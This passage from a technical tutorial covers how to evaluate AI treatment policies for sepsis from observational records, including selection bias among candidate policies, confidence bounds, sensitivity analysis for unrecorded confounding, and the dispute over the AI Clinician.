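A-learning still needs a correct model of the contrast. If it used a model in which escalation has the same effect on everyone, as the faulty regression in the two-stage example did, it would also estimate a gain of about 2 points and wrongly recommend escalation for responders.

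Schulte and colleagues compared Q-learning and A-learning on simulated data sets of 200 patients with a single decision. When all the models were right, Q-learning's rules achieved 97% of the best possible average outcome and A-learning's 95%. When the outcome model was badly wrong, Q-learning's rules did about 10% worse than A-learning's. Q-learning gave more accurate estimates when the outcome model and the model of treatment choices were both slightly wrong, and A-learning did when both were badly wrong. The contrast model was correct in all of these comparisons, which favours A-learning.

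A third approach is direct search, in which the analyst lists candidate rules, estimates the value of each and keeps the best. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) describes a set in which every rule has the form "treat if this measurement is at or below a cut-off", and the analyst searches for the best cut-offs.

Direct search needs no model of survival if the analyst estimates the values by weighting. With the right weights and enough patients, it finds the best rule in the set, but that rule may be poor if the set leaves out an important measurement. Weighting also uses only the patients whose care matched the rule. A doubly robust estimator makes better use of the data, but Wang and Tom point out that, strictly, it needs a new outcome model for every candidate rule. A common shortcut is to reuse the outcome model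 from Q-learning. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016) describes a similar combination of flexible Q-learning with a search over readable rules.

All these methods assume that every confounder was recorded, so a short rule derived from old records can be wrong for the same reason as the AI policy.

### The best of many candidates

Researchers rarely evaluate a single AI policy. They train many versions with different settings and report the one with the highest estimate, which is partly the best policy and partly the luckiest. Suppose that every candidate has a true value of 75%, and that each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, about what 208 equally weighted patients would give. If the errors are independent, the average winning estimate is:

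| Candidates | Average estimate for the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 75% |
| 20 | 80.6% | 75% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 75% |

With 20 candidates, the winner appears 5.6 points better than it is. Policies evaluated on the same patients usually have correlated errors, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value also puts simple rules at a disadvantage. A rule close to current practice usually has a larger effective sample size, so its estimate varies less. Suppose a simple rule has a true value of 77% with a standard error of 1 point, and ten complicated policies each have a true value of 74% with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates averages 81.7%, and the simple rule, although it is the best of the 11, has the highest estimate only about one time in 20.

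The remedy is to choose the policy on one set of patients and judge it on another. Researchers commonly use three sets: one to train the candidates, one to choose among them and one to evaluate the winner. In the example with 20 candidates, the winner's estimate on new patients would average 75%. The simple rule should go through the same steps, because its threshold is also chosen from data. If researchers adjust the policy because they dislike the final result, then evaluate it again on the same patients, those patients have become part of the selection. Splitting also leaves fewer patients for each step, which is a problem when the effective sample size is already small.

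Separate data protect against luck but not against confounding.

### When two actions are nearly tied

The same overestimation occurs at each backward step of Q-learning. Suppose two actions both give 60% survival, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The higher estimate averages 62.8%, so V₂ is 2.8 points too high. If one action were truly 10 points better, the error would be about 0.25 points, and with a 20-point difference it would be almost zero. The error carries back to the first decision, where it can favour whichever drug leads to more near-ties.

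Near-ties also make it hard to calculate a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, in which analysts repeatedly resample their own patients' data, rerun the analysis on each new sample and see how much the answer varies. When two actions are equally good, one will still look slightly better in the data by chance. The new samples are drawn around that chance difference, so the estimate does not vary across them as it would at a true tie, and a 95% interval may contain the right answer more or less than 95% of the time.

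In practice, a near-tie may mean that the departure hardly matters. Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, adapt Q-learning to produce a set of policies instead of a single best one. Their criterion keeps an action if

Q(history, action) ≥ best Q − ε × |best Q|

where ε is the tolerated loss as a share of the best value. They apply the criterion at only one step of the backward calculation, since applying it at every step would make the number of policies grow exponentially. Earlier, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had also proposed sets of near-equivalent actions, but Yazzourh and Moodie designed their method for data that already exist.

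In a simulation with one decision, most of the patients for whom Q-learning picked the wrong treatment were close to the point where the two treatments were equally good. Another simulation covered six months of chemotherapy, with policies trained on 500 simulated patients and tested on 5,000 others. The near-equivalent policies gave almost the same tumour size and toxicity as the best policy, and all of them did better than every constant dose. The policies were compared only with constant doses, so their advantage may come simply from adapting the dose. A rule such as "lower the dose when toxicity rises" would have been a harder test. The simulated patients also differed only in tumour size and toxicity, which may be why so many policies gave similar results.

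Another weakness of the criterion is that the set depends on how the analyst scores the outcome. If the best action gives 90% survival and ε is 0.1, the set includes any action with at least 81% survival. If the analyst instead scores the outcome as minus the death rate, the best value is −10% and the limit is −11%, so an action needs at least 89% survival. A fixed margin chosen by doctors and patients, such as 1 percentage point of survival, avoids this problem.

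If starting vasopressin now and continuing norepinephrine alone really differ by less than such a margin, the hospital can choose based on side effects and cost, and has little reason to test the departure in a trial. But two similar estimates do not prove that the actions are equivalent. An estimated difference of 0.5 points with an interval from −6 to 7 is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. Small losses can also add up over many decisions.

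### Simple baselines in sepsis

Researchers evaluating AI policies for sepsis often did not compare them with simple ones. In *Position*, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared ten policies on the MIMIC-III database: four trained by reinforcement learning, one trained to imitate the doctors, and five naive ones, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses. They used nine metrics, three definitions of the reward and 13 groups of patients, and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 17,550 evaluation experiments.

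Here are some of the results on the full test set for one of the rewards, which penalizes a high risk score at each step and death at the end. Results closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (reinforcement learning) | −3.79 | −0.14 |

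The doctors' actual care scored −4.39. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses beat the doctors and came close to the best reinforcement learning policy. Under the doubly robust estimator, all ten policies beat the doctors by a wide margin, including the one that gave no drugs. It is hard to believe that random dosing is better than doctors' dosing in intensive care, so these results are evidence against the evaluation methods. Naive baselines therefore test whether the evaluation can be trusted, while a good short rule tests whether the AI's complexity is worthwhile.

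The rankings also changed with the reward. The deep Q-network won most often under the risk-score reward, and conservative Q-learning won most often when the reward was survival alone. Under a third reward, based on organ failure, imitating the doctors won more often than any reinforcement learning policy. A team that chose its reward and metric after seeing such results would be selecting the luckiest combination, as it would by choosing among many policies.

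Luo and colleagues found groups of patients in which reinforcement learning beat imitation on nearly every metric, including a group whose risk scores had fallen quickly but unevenly. This result is weak evidence of a benefit, because doctors cannot identify such patients in advance and the treatment affects how quickly a score falls.

Since then, some researchers have moved the comparison to simulators, where they can measure a policy's value by running it. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained on fixed data and tested on simulated patients. It compares a single policy for the whole population with separate policies for each cluster of similar patients and for each individual. With conservative Q-learning, the individual policies led to the least organ failure, but the cluster policies did worse than the single policy.

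Alif and colleagues tested their method of comparing policies by upper and lower limits on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. When they gave the method the true effects of the commonly used actions, all 152,237 declared winners were correct. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, as researchers with real data must, across their test systems about one in ten declared winners was wrong.

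## Bounding the gain when a cause of treatment went unrecorded

In the two-stage example, estimated survival was 78% under the AI policy and 72% under the protocol. The 6-point gain could be wrong because of chance variation among the 1,000 patients, or because the doctors acted on something nobody recorded. An analyst can bound both errors, but adding more patients will narrow only the bounds on the error from chance.

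### Limits on chance

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out to find a lower limit that a policy's true value exceeds with a stated probability, such as 95%. They worked on online advertising, where trying out a bad policy costs money. Their method starts from each case's weighted outcome, wY, whose average is the importance sampling estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

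lower limit = average of wY − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of cases, δ is the accepted risk of error, and b is the largest value wY could take. In the two-stage example the largest weight is 4, so with δ = 0.05 the subtracted term is 4 × √(3.0 / 2,000) = 0.155. The guaranteed survival rate is 62.5%, well below the protocol's 72%. The hospital would need about 6,700 patients in the same proportions to raise the limit to 72%.

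A normal approximation with normalised weights, as in weighted importance sampling, gives a lower limit of about 74% from the same 1,000 patients. It is tighter because it uses the spread of the observed outcomes instead of the worst possible spread, but it has no guarantee. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested this trade-off on simulated data with a long upper tail. Their strict limit was never wrong in 100,000 trials, though they had allowed a 5% error rate. A limit from the t-test was also too cautious in small samples, while one from the bootstrap had an error rate close to 5%. Either approximation could do worse on other data. Jiang and Li note that researchers usually use normal approximations because strict intervals are too pessimistic. The approximation is reasonable when the largest weight is 4, but not when one patient accounts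 for most of the total weight.

Long sequences loosen the guarantee because b is a product of ratios, one for each decision. If doctors take the AI's action 80% of the time at each of 18 steps, a patient whose care matched the AI's recommendation at every step has a weight of 1/0.8^18, or about 56. Getting the Hoeffding limit within 5 points of the estimate would then take about 1.8 million patients.

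In their first paper, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 simulated runs of a 20-step driving task and estimated a value of 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Hoeffding lower limit was −5,831,000 because it depends on the largest possible weighted outcome, which was about 2.5 billion, although the largest they observed was about 316. Their own method gave a lower limit of 0.154. It caps every weighted outcome, in this case at about 100, so the limit no longer depends on the largest possible one. The limit remains valid because capping can only lower the average. They choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculate the limit from the rest. In the two-stage example, the method would give only about 63%, because there are no extreme weights to cap.

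These guarantees don't account for errors in a hospital's estimates of how likely doctors were to take each action, or for unrecorded confounding. With a million patients like those in the frailty example, Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of 83.8% on survival under early use of the useless drug, when the true survival rate is 75%.

### Bounds without assumptions

In the two-stage example, the care of 370 patients matched the AI policy, and 303 of them survived. The other 630 received different care. If we assume nothing about why doctors chose as they did, the policy's value could be anywhere from 30.3%, if all 630 would have died under it, to 93.3%, if all would have survived.

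The interval is 63 points wide because 63% of patients did not match, and a million patients in the same proportions would give the same interval. For the protocol, 330 patients matched and 252 survived, so its value lies between 25.2% and 92.2%. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, credit bounds of this kind to the economist Charles Manski and note that they are too wide to show that one action is better than another. For a single choice between two actions, the bounds on the difference always include zero.

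Trusting part of the record narrows the range. Suppose the hospital is confident that it recorded the reasons for every decision except whether to escalate treatment for non-responders. Of the 200 non-responders on drug B, 100 escalated and 60 of those survived. The other 100 might all have died or all have survived if they had escalated, so survival under escalation lies between 30% and 80%. Responders contribute 0.6 × 90 = 54 points to the AI policy's value, so the total lies between 54 + 0.4 × 30 = 66% and 54 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%. This range still includes the protocol's 72%.

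### Limiting the hidden factor's influence

Most analysts would accept that doctors had unrecorded reasons without believing that those reasons decided everything. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, puts a number on how much the reasons mattered. It uses the odds of an action, meaning the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it:

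1/Γ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden factor) ÷ (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

Γ is the sensitivity parameter. A value of 1 means no unrecorded confounding, and larger values allow the hidden factor more influence.

Doctors escalated treatment for half of the non-responders, so the odds of escalation given the record alone are 1. With Γ = 2, the odds for a particular patient could be from 1/2 to 2, a probability of 33% to 67%. The correct weight for an escalated patient, one divided by that probability, is then between 1.5 and 3 instead of 2.

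In the worst case for the AI policy, the 60 survivors were the patients doctors were most inclined to escalate, so each survivor has a weight of 1.5 and each of the 40 who died has a weight of 3. Survival under escalation is then (60 × 1.5) / (60 × 1.5 + 40 × 3) = 42.9%. Swapping the weights gives the best case, 75%. The AI policy's value therefore lies between 54 + 0.4 × 42.9 = 71.1% and 54 + 0.4 × 75 = 84%. If a trial has established that the protocol's value is 72%, the AI policy's advantage could fall to zero at a Γ of about 1.83.

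These bounds are valid but wider than necessary. In the worst case above, the weights of the 100 escalated patients add up to 210, although they represent only 200 non-responders. Requiring a total of 200 lowers the weight of each death to 2.75, and survival under escalation becomes 90/200 = 45%. In the best case, it becomes 70%. Statisticians call these narrower bounds sharp, because every value between them is compatible with both the data and Γ.

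| Γ | Doctors' chance of escalating | AI policy's value, simple bounds | AI policy's value, sharp bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 74.0% to 81.7% | 74.0% to 80.7% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 71.1% to 84.0% | 72.0% to 82.0% |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 67.3% to 86.7% | 70.0% to 83.3% |

With sharp bounds, the AI policy's advantage over the protocol can vanish only when Γ reaches 2. But the bounds in the table do not account for chance. When Γ is 2, a 95% lower confidence limit on the 72% is about 68.5%. Allowing for both chance and confounding, the advantage is no longer secure once Γ reaches about 1.2.

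### Sharper bounds and what they add

The protocol also escalates treatment for non-responders, so if its 72% came from the same records, the hidden factor could distort that figure too. With Γ = 2, the protocol's value would lie between 63% and 78%, which overlaps the AI policy's range of 72% to 82%. This overlap can mislead because both values depend on how well escalation works. If escalation works equally well after either drug, and s is the percentage of non-responders who survive it, the AI policy's value is 54 + 0.4s and the protocol's is 36 + 0.6s. The gain is then 18 − 0.2s, which falls from 9 points to 4 as s rises from 45 to 70, so under this assumption the AI policy does better for every s in that range.

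In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive sharp lower bounds for a single decision, both on a policy's value and on its improvement over a baseline. An earlier method used a loose bound on the improvement, which made its policies overly cautious. The new bounds can also change which policy looks best. In data from an American job-training programme, an analysis that ignored hidden confounding recommended training for nearly everyone. As the researchers allowed for more confounding, their method narrowed the offer to people with more education but low previous earnings.

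A dose of norepinephrine can take any value in a range, which the yes-or-no version of the model doesn't cover. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, uses two invented systems that generate identical records to show how badly dose data can mislead. If x is the dose and higher outcomes are better, the average outcome is 1 − x² in one system and x² + ½ in the other, so a dose of zero is best in the first and worst in the second. Zhang derives sharp bounds by limiting how fast outcomes can change with the dose and, among patients who share the same hidden factor, how fast the chance of receiving a dose can change with its size. The bounds apply even to doses that doctors never gave, but the analyst has to choose both limits in advance, and the method covers only a single decision.

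### How confounding compounds over a sequence

Importance weights multiply across decisions, and so do their errors. If p is the probability that doctors take an action, a hidden factor of strength Γ can make the true weight for that step at most p + (1 − p) × Γ times the estimated one. This limit is close to Γ for actions doctors rarely take, so even a slight hidden influence of Γ = 1.2 can produce an error of up to 1.2^18, or about 27 times, over 18 steps. If doctors took the action half the time at each step, the limit is 5.6, and if they took it 80% of the time, it is 2.0. Hidden confounding can therefore distort estimates most for policies that repeatedly recommend unusual actions.

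Namkoong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a treatment that does nothing. Half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, and doctors can only slightly tell the two groups apart. Suppose they give the treatment to 52.3% of the first group and 47.7% of the second at each decision. After one decision, survival is 4.6 percentage points higher among the treated. After 18 decisions, 83.8% of those treated every time survive, compared with 16.2% of those never treated, although 50% would survive if all patients were treated every time or if none ever were.

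The error grows this way because the same hidden factor pushes every decision in the same direction. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) explains that if an independent hidden factor arises at each stage, the analyst can work out the worst case one stage at a time, moving backwards as in Q-learning. A persistent factor, such as frailty, makes the calculation much harder.

### When only one decision is confounded

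Namkoong and colleagues avoid the compounding by assuming that a hidden factor influenced only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is the first choice of antibiotics in sepsis. Undiagnosed heart failure may delay the sepsis diagnosis and the antibiotics, while clinicians base later decisions on vital signs and laboratory results that the hospital records.

Their Γ follows an older definition by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which compares the odds of treatment for two patients with the same record but different hidden factors. The marginal definition compares one patient's odds with the average for patients with that record. A marginal Γ of 2 allows one patient's odds to be half the average and another's to be twice the average, a ratio of 4, so readers can't compare values of Γ between studies without checking the definition. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental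 effects* (2026) uses Rosenbaum's definition for a single decision and the marginal one for repeated treatment.

To find the lower bound, Namkoong and colleagues fit a pessimistic regression that penalises predictions that are too high Γ times as heavily as predictions that are too low. For the escalated non-responders in the two-stage example, the prediction f minimises 60 × (1 − f)² + Γ × 40 × f², which gives f = 60 / (60 + 40Γ), or 42.9% when Γ is 2. This is the worst-case survival for the 100 patients whom doctors did not escalate. Survival among the 100 whom they did escalate remains at the observed 60%, so the average is 51.4% and the AI policy's value is at least 74.6%. Under this definition, Γ would have to reach 3.5 before the AI policy's advantage could vanish.

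The researchers tested the method on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, comparing policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. On records generated with a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies good outcomes by 1/Γ and bad ones by Γ, showed this only up to 1.75.

They also simulated speech therapy for children with autism. In one version, standard off-policy evaluation wrongly ranked a policy that adapted the therapy to each child's progress above the alternative. With Γ set to its true value of 2, the lower bound showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage.

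The researchers built the simulators to satisfy the method's assumption, so these results show that the method works when that assumption is true. For vasopressin the assumption is hard to defend, because doctors reassess the patient at the bedside every hour. The assumption suits an evaluation of one departure followed by usual care much better, because only the decision to depart then needs a weight. Namkoong and colleagues found too few matching patients for reliable estimates beyond about ten steps. They add that allowing even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method.

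### Bounds for long horizons

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every decision but restrict the hidden factor. It can be a fixed trait, such as a patient's attitude to risk, or something that arises anew at each step, but earlier treatment must not affect it. They also assume that the process continues indefinitely and that the reward depends only on the recorded state.

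Under these assumptions, the analyst can give each recorded state a single weight instead of multiplying weights along each patient's history. The weight is the share of time patients would spend in that state under the AI policy, divided by the share they spend in it under current practice. The weights must be consistent with each other, because the time spent in a state depends on how often patients arrive from other states. Kallus and Zhou search for the highest and lowest average reward among all the weights that meet this condition, match the records and respect the chosen Γ. They prove that these bounds are sharp.

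The evidence comes from very small problems. In one with two states, the true value was 1.5, and the bounds contained it once Γ reached 3, the strength of the hidden factor. In a grid of nine squares with an unrecorded wind, the bounds converged as the records grew from 250 steps to 10,000. The search is difficult even at this size, and Kallus and Zhou's method requires a limited number of distinct states.

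The method seems better suited to a chronic condition such as diabetes than to intensive care, where a stay ends in discharge or death within days. Its main assumption would also fail if the hidden factor were something like organ damage, which blood-pressure drugs can cause. Kallus and Zhou recommend using their bounds to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not as a substitute for either.

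### Arguing for a value of Γ

Analysts can't determine Γ from the data, so they have to argue for a plausible value. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. For a benchmark, Jin and colleagues leave out each recorded factor in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change.

Suppose doctors escalate for 50% of non-responders overall, but for 62% of those with high lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) and 38% of the rest. Leaving out lactate would change the odds of escalation for the high-lactate group from 0.62/0.38 = 1.63 to 1, so a hidden factor as influential as lactate would correspond to a Γ of about 1.6. Since the AI policy's advantage could vanish only at Γ = 2, the analyst could argue that a hidden factor would have to influence doctors more than lactate does to erase the advantage, at least before allowing for chance.

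The argument can fail in several ways. If blood pressure carries much of the same information as lactate, leaving out lactate alone will barely change the odds, so lactate will look less influential than it is. Several hidden factors may act together. Because Γ limits the influence on every patient, an average change in the odds is too low a benchmark.

Most importantly, the hidden factor may influence doctors' decisions more than any recorded factor does. In the frailty example, doctors gave the drug early to 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones. The odds of early treatment were 4 and 1/4, compared with 1 overall, so the true marginal Γ was 4. The sharp bounds on the useless drug's effect include zero once Γ reaches 2.1, so an analyst might be falsely reassured if no recorded factor exceeded 1.6.

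A randomised comparison, if one exists, gives a better basis for choosing Γ. In the job-training data, eligibility for the programme had been assigned at random. Jin and colleagues used that assignment to calculate separate bounds, then chose the smallest Γ at which the lower limit from their own method was no higher than the lower limit from the randomised comparison. A hospital could do something similar with a past trial of a related treatment.

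### The E-value

Medical papers often report an E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the recorded factors, to explain away an association completely. If RR is the observed risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the frailty example, 34% of patients died without early treatment and 16% died with it. The risk ratio is 2.125, and the E-value is 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125) = 3.7. A hidden factor with risk ratios of 3.7 for both treatment and death could produce the whole association. Frailty was strong enough to do this, because frail patients were four times as likely to die and four times as common in the untreated group.

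To allow for chance, researchers also calculate the E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1. If the interval includes 1, that E-value is 1, meaning no confounding is needed to explain the result.

The E-value depends on whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. Counting survivors in the same data gives a risk ratio of 84/66 = 1.27 and an E-value of only 1.9. The formula also compares two treatment groups, so it doesn't account for how confounding builds up over an AI policy's many decisions. A high E-value doesn't rule out other errors either, such as a badly chosen time zero.

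### Proxies and instruments

Extra data can sometimes restore a single estimate. A proxy is a recorded measurement that reflects the hidden factor imperfectly. In the frailty example, suppose a nurse's mobility note is right about frailty for 80% of patients. Comparing patients with the same note lowers the useless drug's apparent benefit only from 18 points to 13. Proxy methods go further by combining several measurements to work out how much each one misses. Kallus and Zhou note that one such method needs, in effect, a proxy for every hidden factor, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what the factors are.

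An instrument is something that changes which treatment patients receive but is unrelated to the hidden factors and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose patients arrive on odd and even days at random, and the odd-day team gives vasopressin early to 60% of patients while the even-day team gives it early to 40%. If survival is 75% on odd days and 74% on even days, the estimated effect of early vasopressin is 1 / 0.2 = 5 points. But if the odd-day team has better nurses who raise survival by 1 point, the true effect is zero.

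Jin and colleagues explain that a valid instrument with two values, such as odd and even days, usually gives the effect only for patients whose treatment it changed, and a hospital can't pick out those patients in advance. For sequences of decisions, *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* describes recent instrument methods that rank some treatment strategies without estimating the exact value of each.

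### Deciding with a lower bound

A cautious rule is to prefer the AI policy only if the lower bound on its value is above the protocol's value. Thomas and colleagues use this rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm selects one candidate policy on a fifth of the data and tests it once on the rest. If the lower bound does not reach the required value, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

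In the two-stage example, whether the AI policy passes depends on which errors the bound covers. It passes with the normal approximation, at 74% against the protocol's 72%, but fails with Hoeffding's inequality. It also fails if the hospital allows for both chance and a Γ of 2.

The objection is that this rule favours the status quo, even when the evidence behind the protocol is weak. With Γ = 3, the AI policy's value lies between 70% and 83.3%. Adopting it would cost at most 2 points of survival, while rejecting it could cost more than 11, yet the rule rejects it. Saghafian, in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, argues that judging policies by their worst case usually produces overly conservative decisions, and recommends a weighted score instead:

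score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

Here α measures pessimism, and setting α = 1 gives the cautious rule. With Γ = 3, the AI policy beats the protocol for any α below 0.85.

Saghafian applied the idea to drug treatment after kidney transplants, using more than 63,000 observations from the Mayo Clinic. The estimated improvement over actual care ranged from 10% to 42% for one method and from 10% to 32% for another, depending on α. In simulations, a middle value of α came closest to matching an imaginary decision-maker who knew the true causes. The clinical gains are estimates from old records, and α expresses an attitude to risk, which cannot be estimated from the data. A developer who chose α after seeing the bounds could justify almost any policy whose best case beats the protocol, so the hospital should set α before the developer sees them.

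There is also good reason to hold the AI policy to a higher standard than the protocol when the protocol's value comes from a trial and the AI policy's comes from old records. But even if the AI policy is rejected for routine use, its range of 70% to 83.3%, against 72% for the protocol, is a strong case for a trial, because the possible benefit is large and the possible loss is small if Γ is no more than 3.

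## Testing an apparent gain for hidden bias

A sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to erase a gain, but not whether such a factor exists. Other checks test for the bias itself. Several are relevant to the dispute over the AI Clinician, a widely cited system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis.

### The AI Clinician's estimated gain

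*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends sepsis treatment. The researchers developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, from a database called eRI. Every four hours, the system uses 48 recorded variables to place a patient in one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of blood-pressure drugs. Survival scored +100 and death −100. The researchers trained 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit for performance on Boston patients they had held back.

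On the eRI patients, weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Scores shrink by 1% with each additional step, so if stays had about 14 steps, as they did in Boston, a policy that saved everyone would score about 87. On that scale, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to 83% survival, close to the 83.6% of patients who actually survived. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 98%, so better doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths. The same paper notes that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed.

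The gain also depended on the model of the doctors' choices. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and tried 500 versions of that model, the AI policy's lower limit stayed above the doctors' upper limit in only 66.4% of them.

The way the researchers handled patients who had moved to comfort care may also have introduced bias. They excluded anyone who had received blood-pressure drugs, was off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours, but kept patients who came off the drugs and lived. If a doctor stopped the drugs too early and the patient died, the rule would remove that death too, so stopping the drugs would look safer than it is.

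### Why matching doses go with survival

The second piece of evidence was a concordance analysis. Komorowski and colleagues subtracted the recommended dose from the dose each patient received, averaged the gap over the stay and plotted mortality against it. Mortality was lowest where the gap was close to zero and rose as the gap widened in either direction. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that mortality was mostly lower when doctors' doses differed little from the model's. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes a similar pattern for a fluid policy, with the lowest mortality among patients who received close to the recommended volume.

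Most of the AI Clinician's matches with doctors on blood-pressure drugs were cases where both chose no drug. Doctors gave none 83% of the time and the AI recommended none 70% of the time, so they must have agreed on no drug at least 53% of the time (83 + 70 − 100). Doses matched 58% of the time overall, so at least about nine in ten matches involved no drug.

An invented example shows how this affects the plot. Of 1,000 patients, 700 are mildly ill and receive no drug, and 5% of them die. The other 300 are severely ill. Doctors give 100 of them a dose of 0.1, another 100 a dose of 0.3 and the rest a dose of 0.5, and 40% die at each dose. The AI recommends no drug for the mildly ill patients and a dose of 0.3 for the severely ill ones.

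| Dose given minus AI's dose | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100 severe | 40 | 40% |
| 0 | 700 mild, 100 severe | 75 | 9.4% |
| +0.2 | 100 severe | 40 | 40% |

The dose makes no difference in this example, but mortality is far lower when doctors gave the dose the AI recommended. The dip at zero would be just as deep if the AI recommended 0.1 or 0.5 for severe cases. It would be even deeper if the AI never recommended the drug, because all the matching patients would then be mild cases, whose mortality is 5%.

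Researchers can therefore test a concordance plot by drawing the same plot for a no-drug rule. A rule that picks doses at random is a weaker test. If the random rule chose among the four doses with equal probability, mortality in the example would be 15.5% whether or not the doses matched, so the AI would look better than random without being better. Comparing only severe patients would remove the dip in this example, but only because severity was recorded.

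In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues concede another flaw in their plot. Because they averaged the gap over the stay, a patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They offer a second plot using the total of the absolute gaps, which showed a different pattern. This total is also flawed because it tends to grow with length of stay and dose size, both of which can reflect how ill the patient is.

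### The no-drug policy and the sickest patients

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a no-drug policy had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They called this counterintuitive and suspected a problem with the model or the evaluation method. Komorowski and colleagues explained in their reply that weighted importance sampling had scored the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because everyone else had received a drug. They denied that this affected the AI policy, which recommends more blood-pressure drugs than doctors gave.

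The reply explains the no-drug result well, but it doesn't show that the AI policy's score is free of bias. A policy can recommend more drugs on average and still get most of its score from patients who were doing well. Anyone with the data could run a balance check on a trait recorded before the first decision. The eRI patients had an average initial organ-failure score of 6.4, and a much lower weighted average would mean that the evaluation favoured healthier patients. A match wouldn't rule out differences in unrecorded traits or differences that arise later in the stay.

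Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician, using 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both fluid and blood-pressure drugs. Mortality was 40% in this group, and the estimated value of their best policy corresponded to a mortality of about 30%. They also published one patient's chart, in which blood pressure was below the recommended 65 for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and their AI recommended no treatment.

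They suggest that the cause is the link between treatment and death in the records. Some patients die despite the best care, and an algorithm may learn to avoid the treatments those patients received. Importance sampling then gives these patients almost no weight because the AI would have treated them differently. This fits the earlier finding by Gottesman's group that policies trained on sepsis records recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Weighting patients this way can be sound, because similar patients whose care did match the AI's recommendations should count for more. It fails when hardly any such patients exist, or when the records lack the reasons for the difference in care.

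Komorowski and colleagues objected that the chart came from a different model with different patients, and that one example proves nothing. They also found the case odd because the doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the drug dose, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. These objections are fair, but the last one also supports the critics. If doctors had an unrecorded reason to hold back, an algorithm trained on such records could wrongly learn that holding back is good treatment.

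To show that their policy avoids untested actions, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment, and would need testing in trials.

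### Reviewing cases with clinicians

A single chart can reveal a dangerous recommendation but not how common such recommendations are. To estimate that, reviewers need a random sample of departures, with the sickest patients oversampled. They should see the AI's recommendation and the doctor's action in random order, without knowing which is which or what happened to the patient. If they review 30 randomly chosen departures and find none dangerous, up to about 10% of all departures could still be dangerous.

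*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes a more detailed form of review, in which experts scored the quality of the possible combinations of fluid and blood pressure drug doses for each patient case. With such scores, reviewers can distinguish a recommendation that narrowly misses the best dose from one that is badly wrong.

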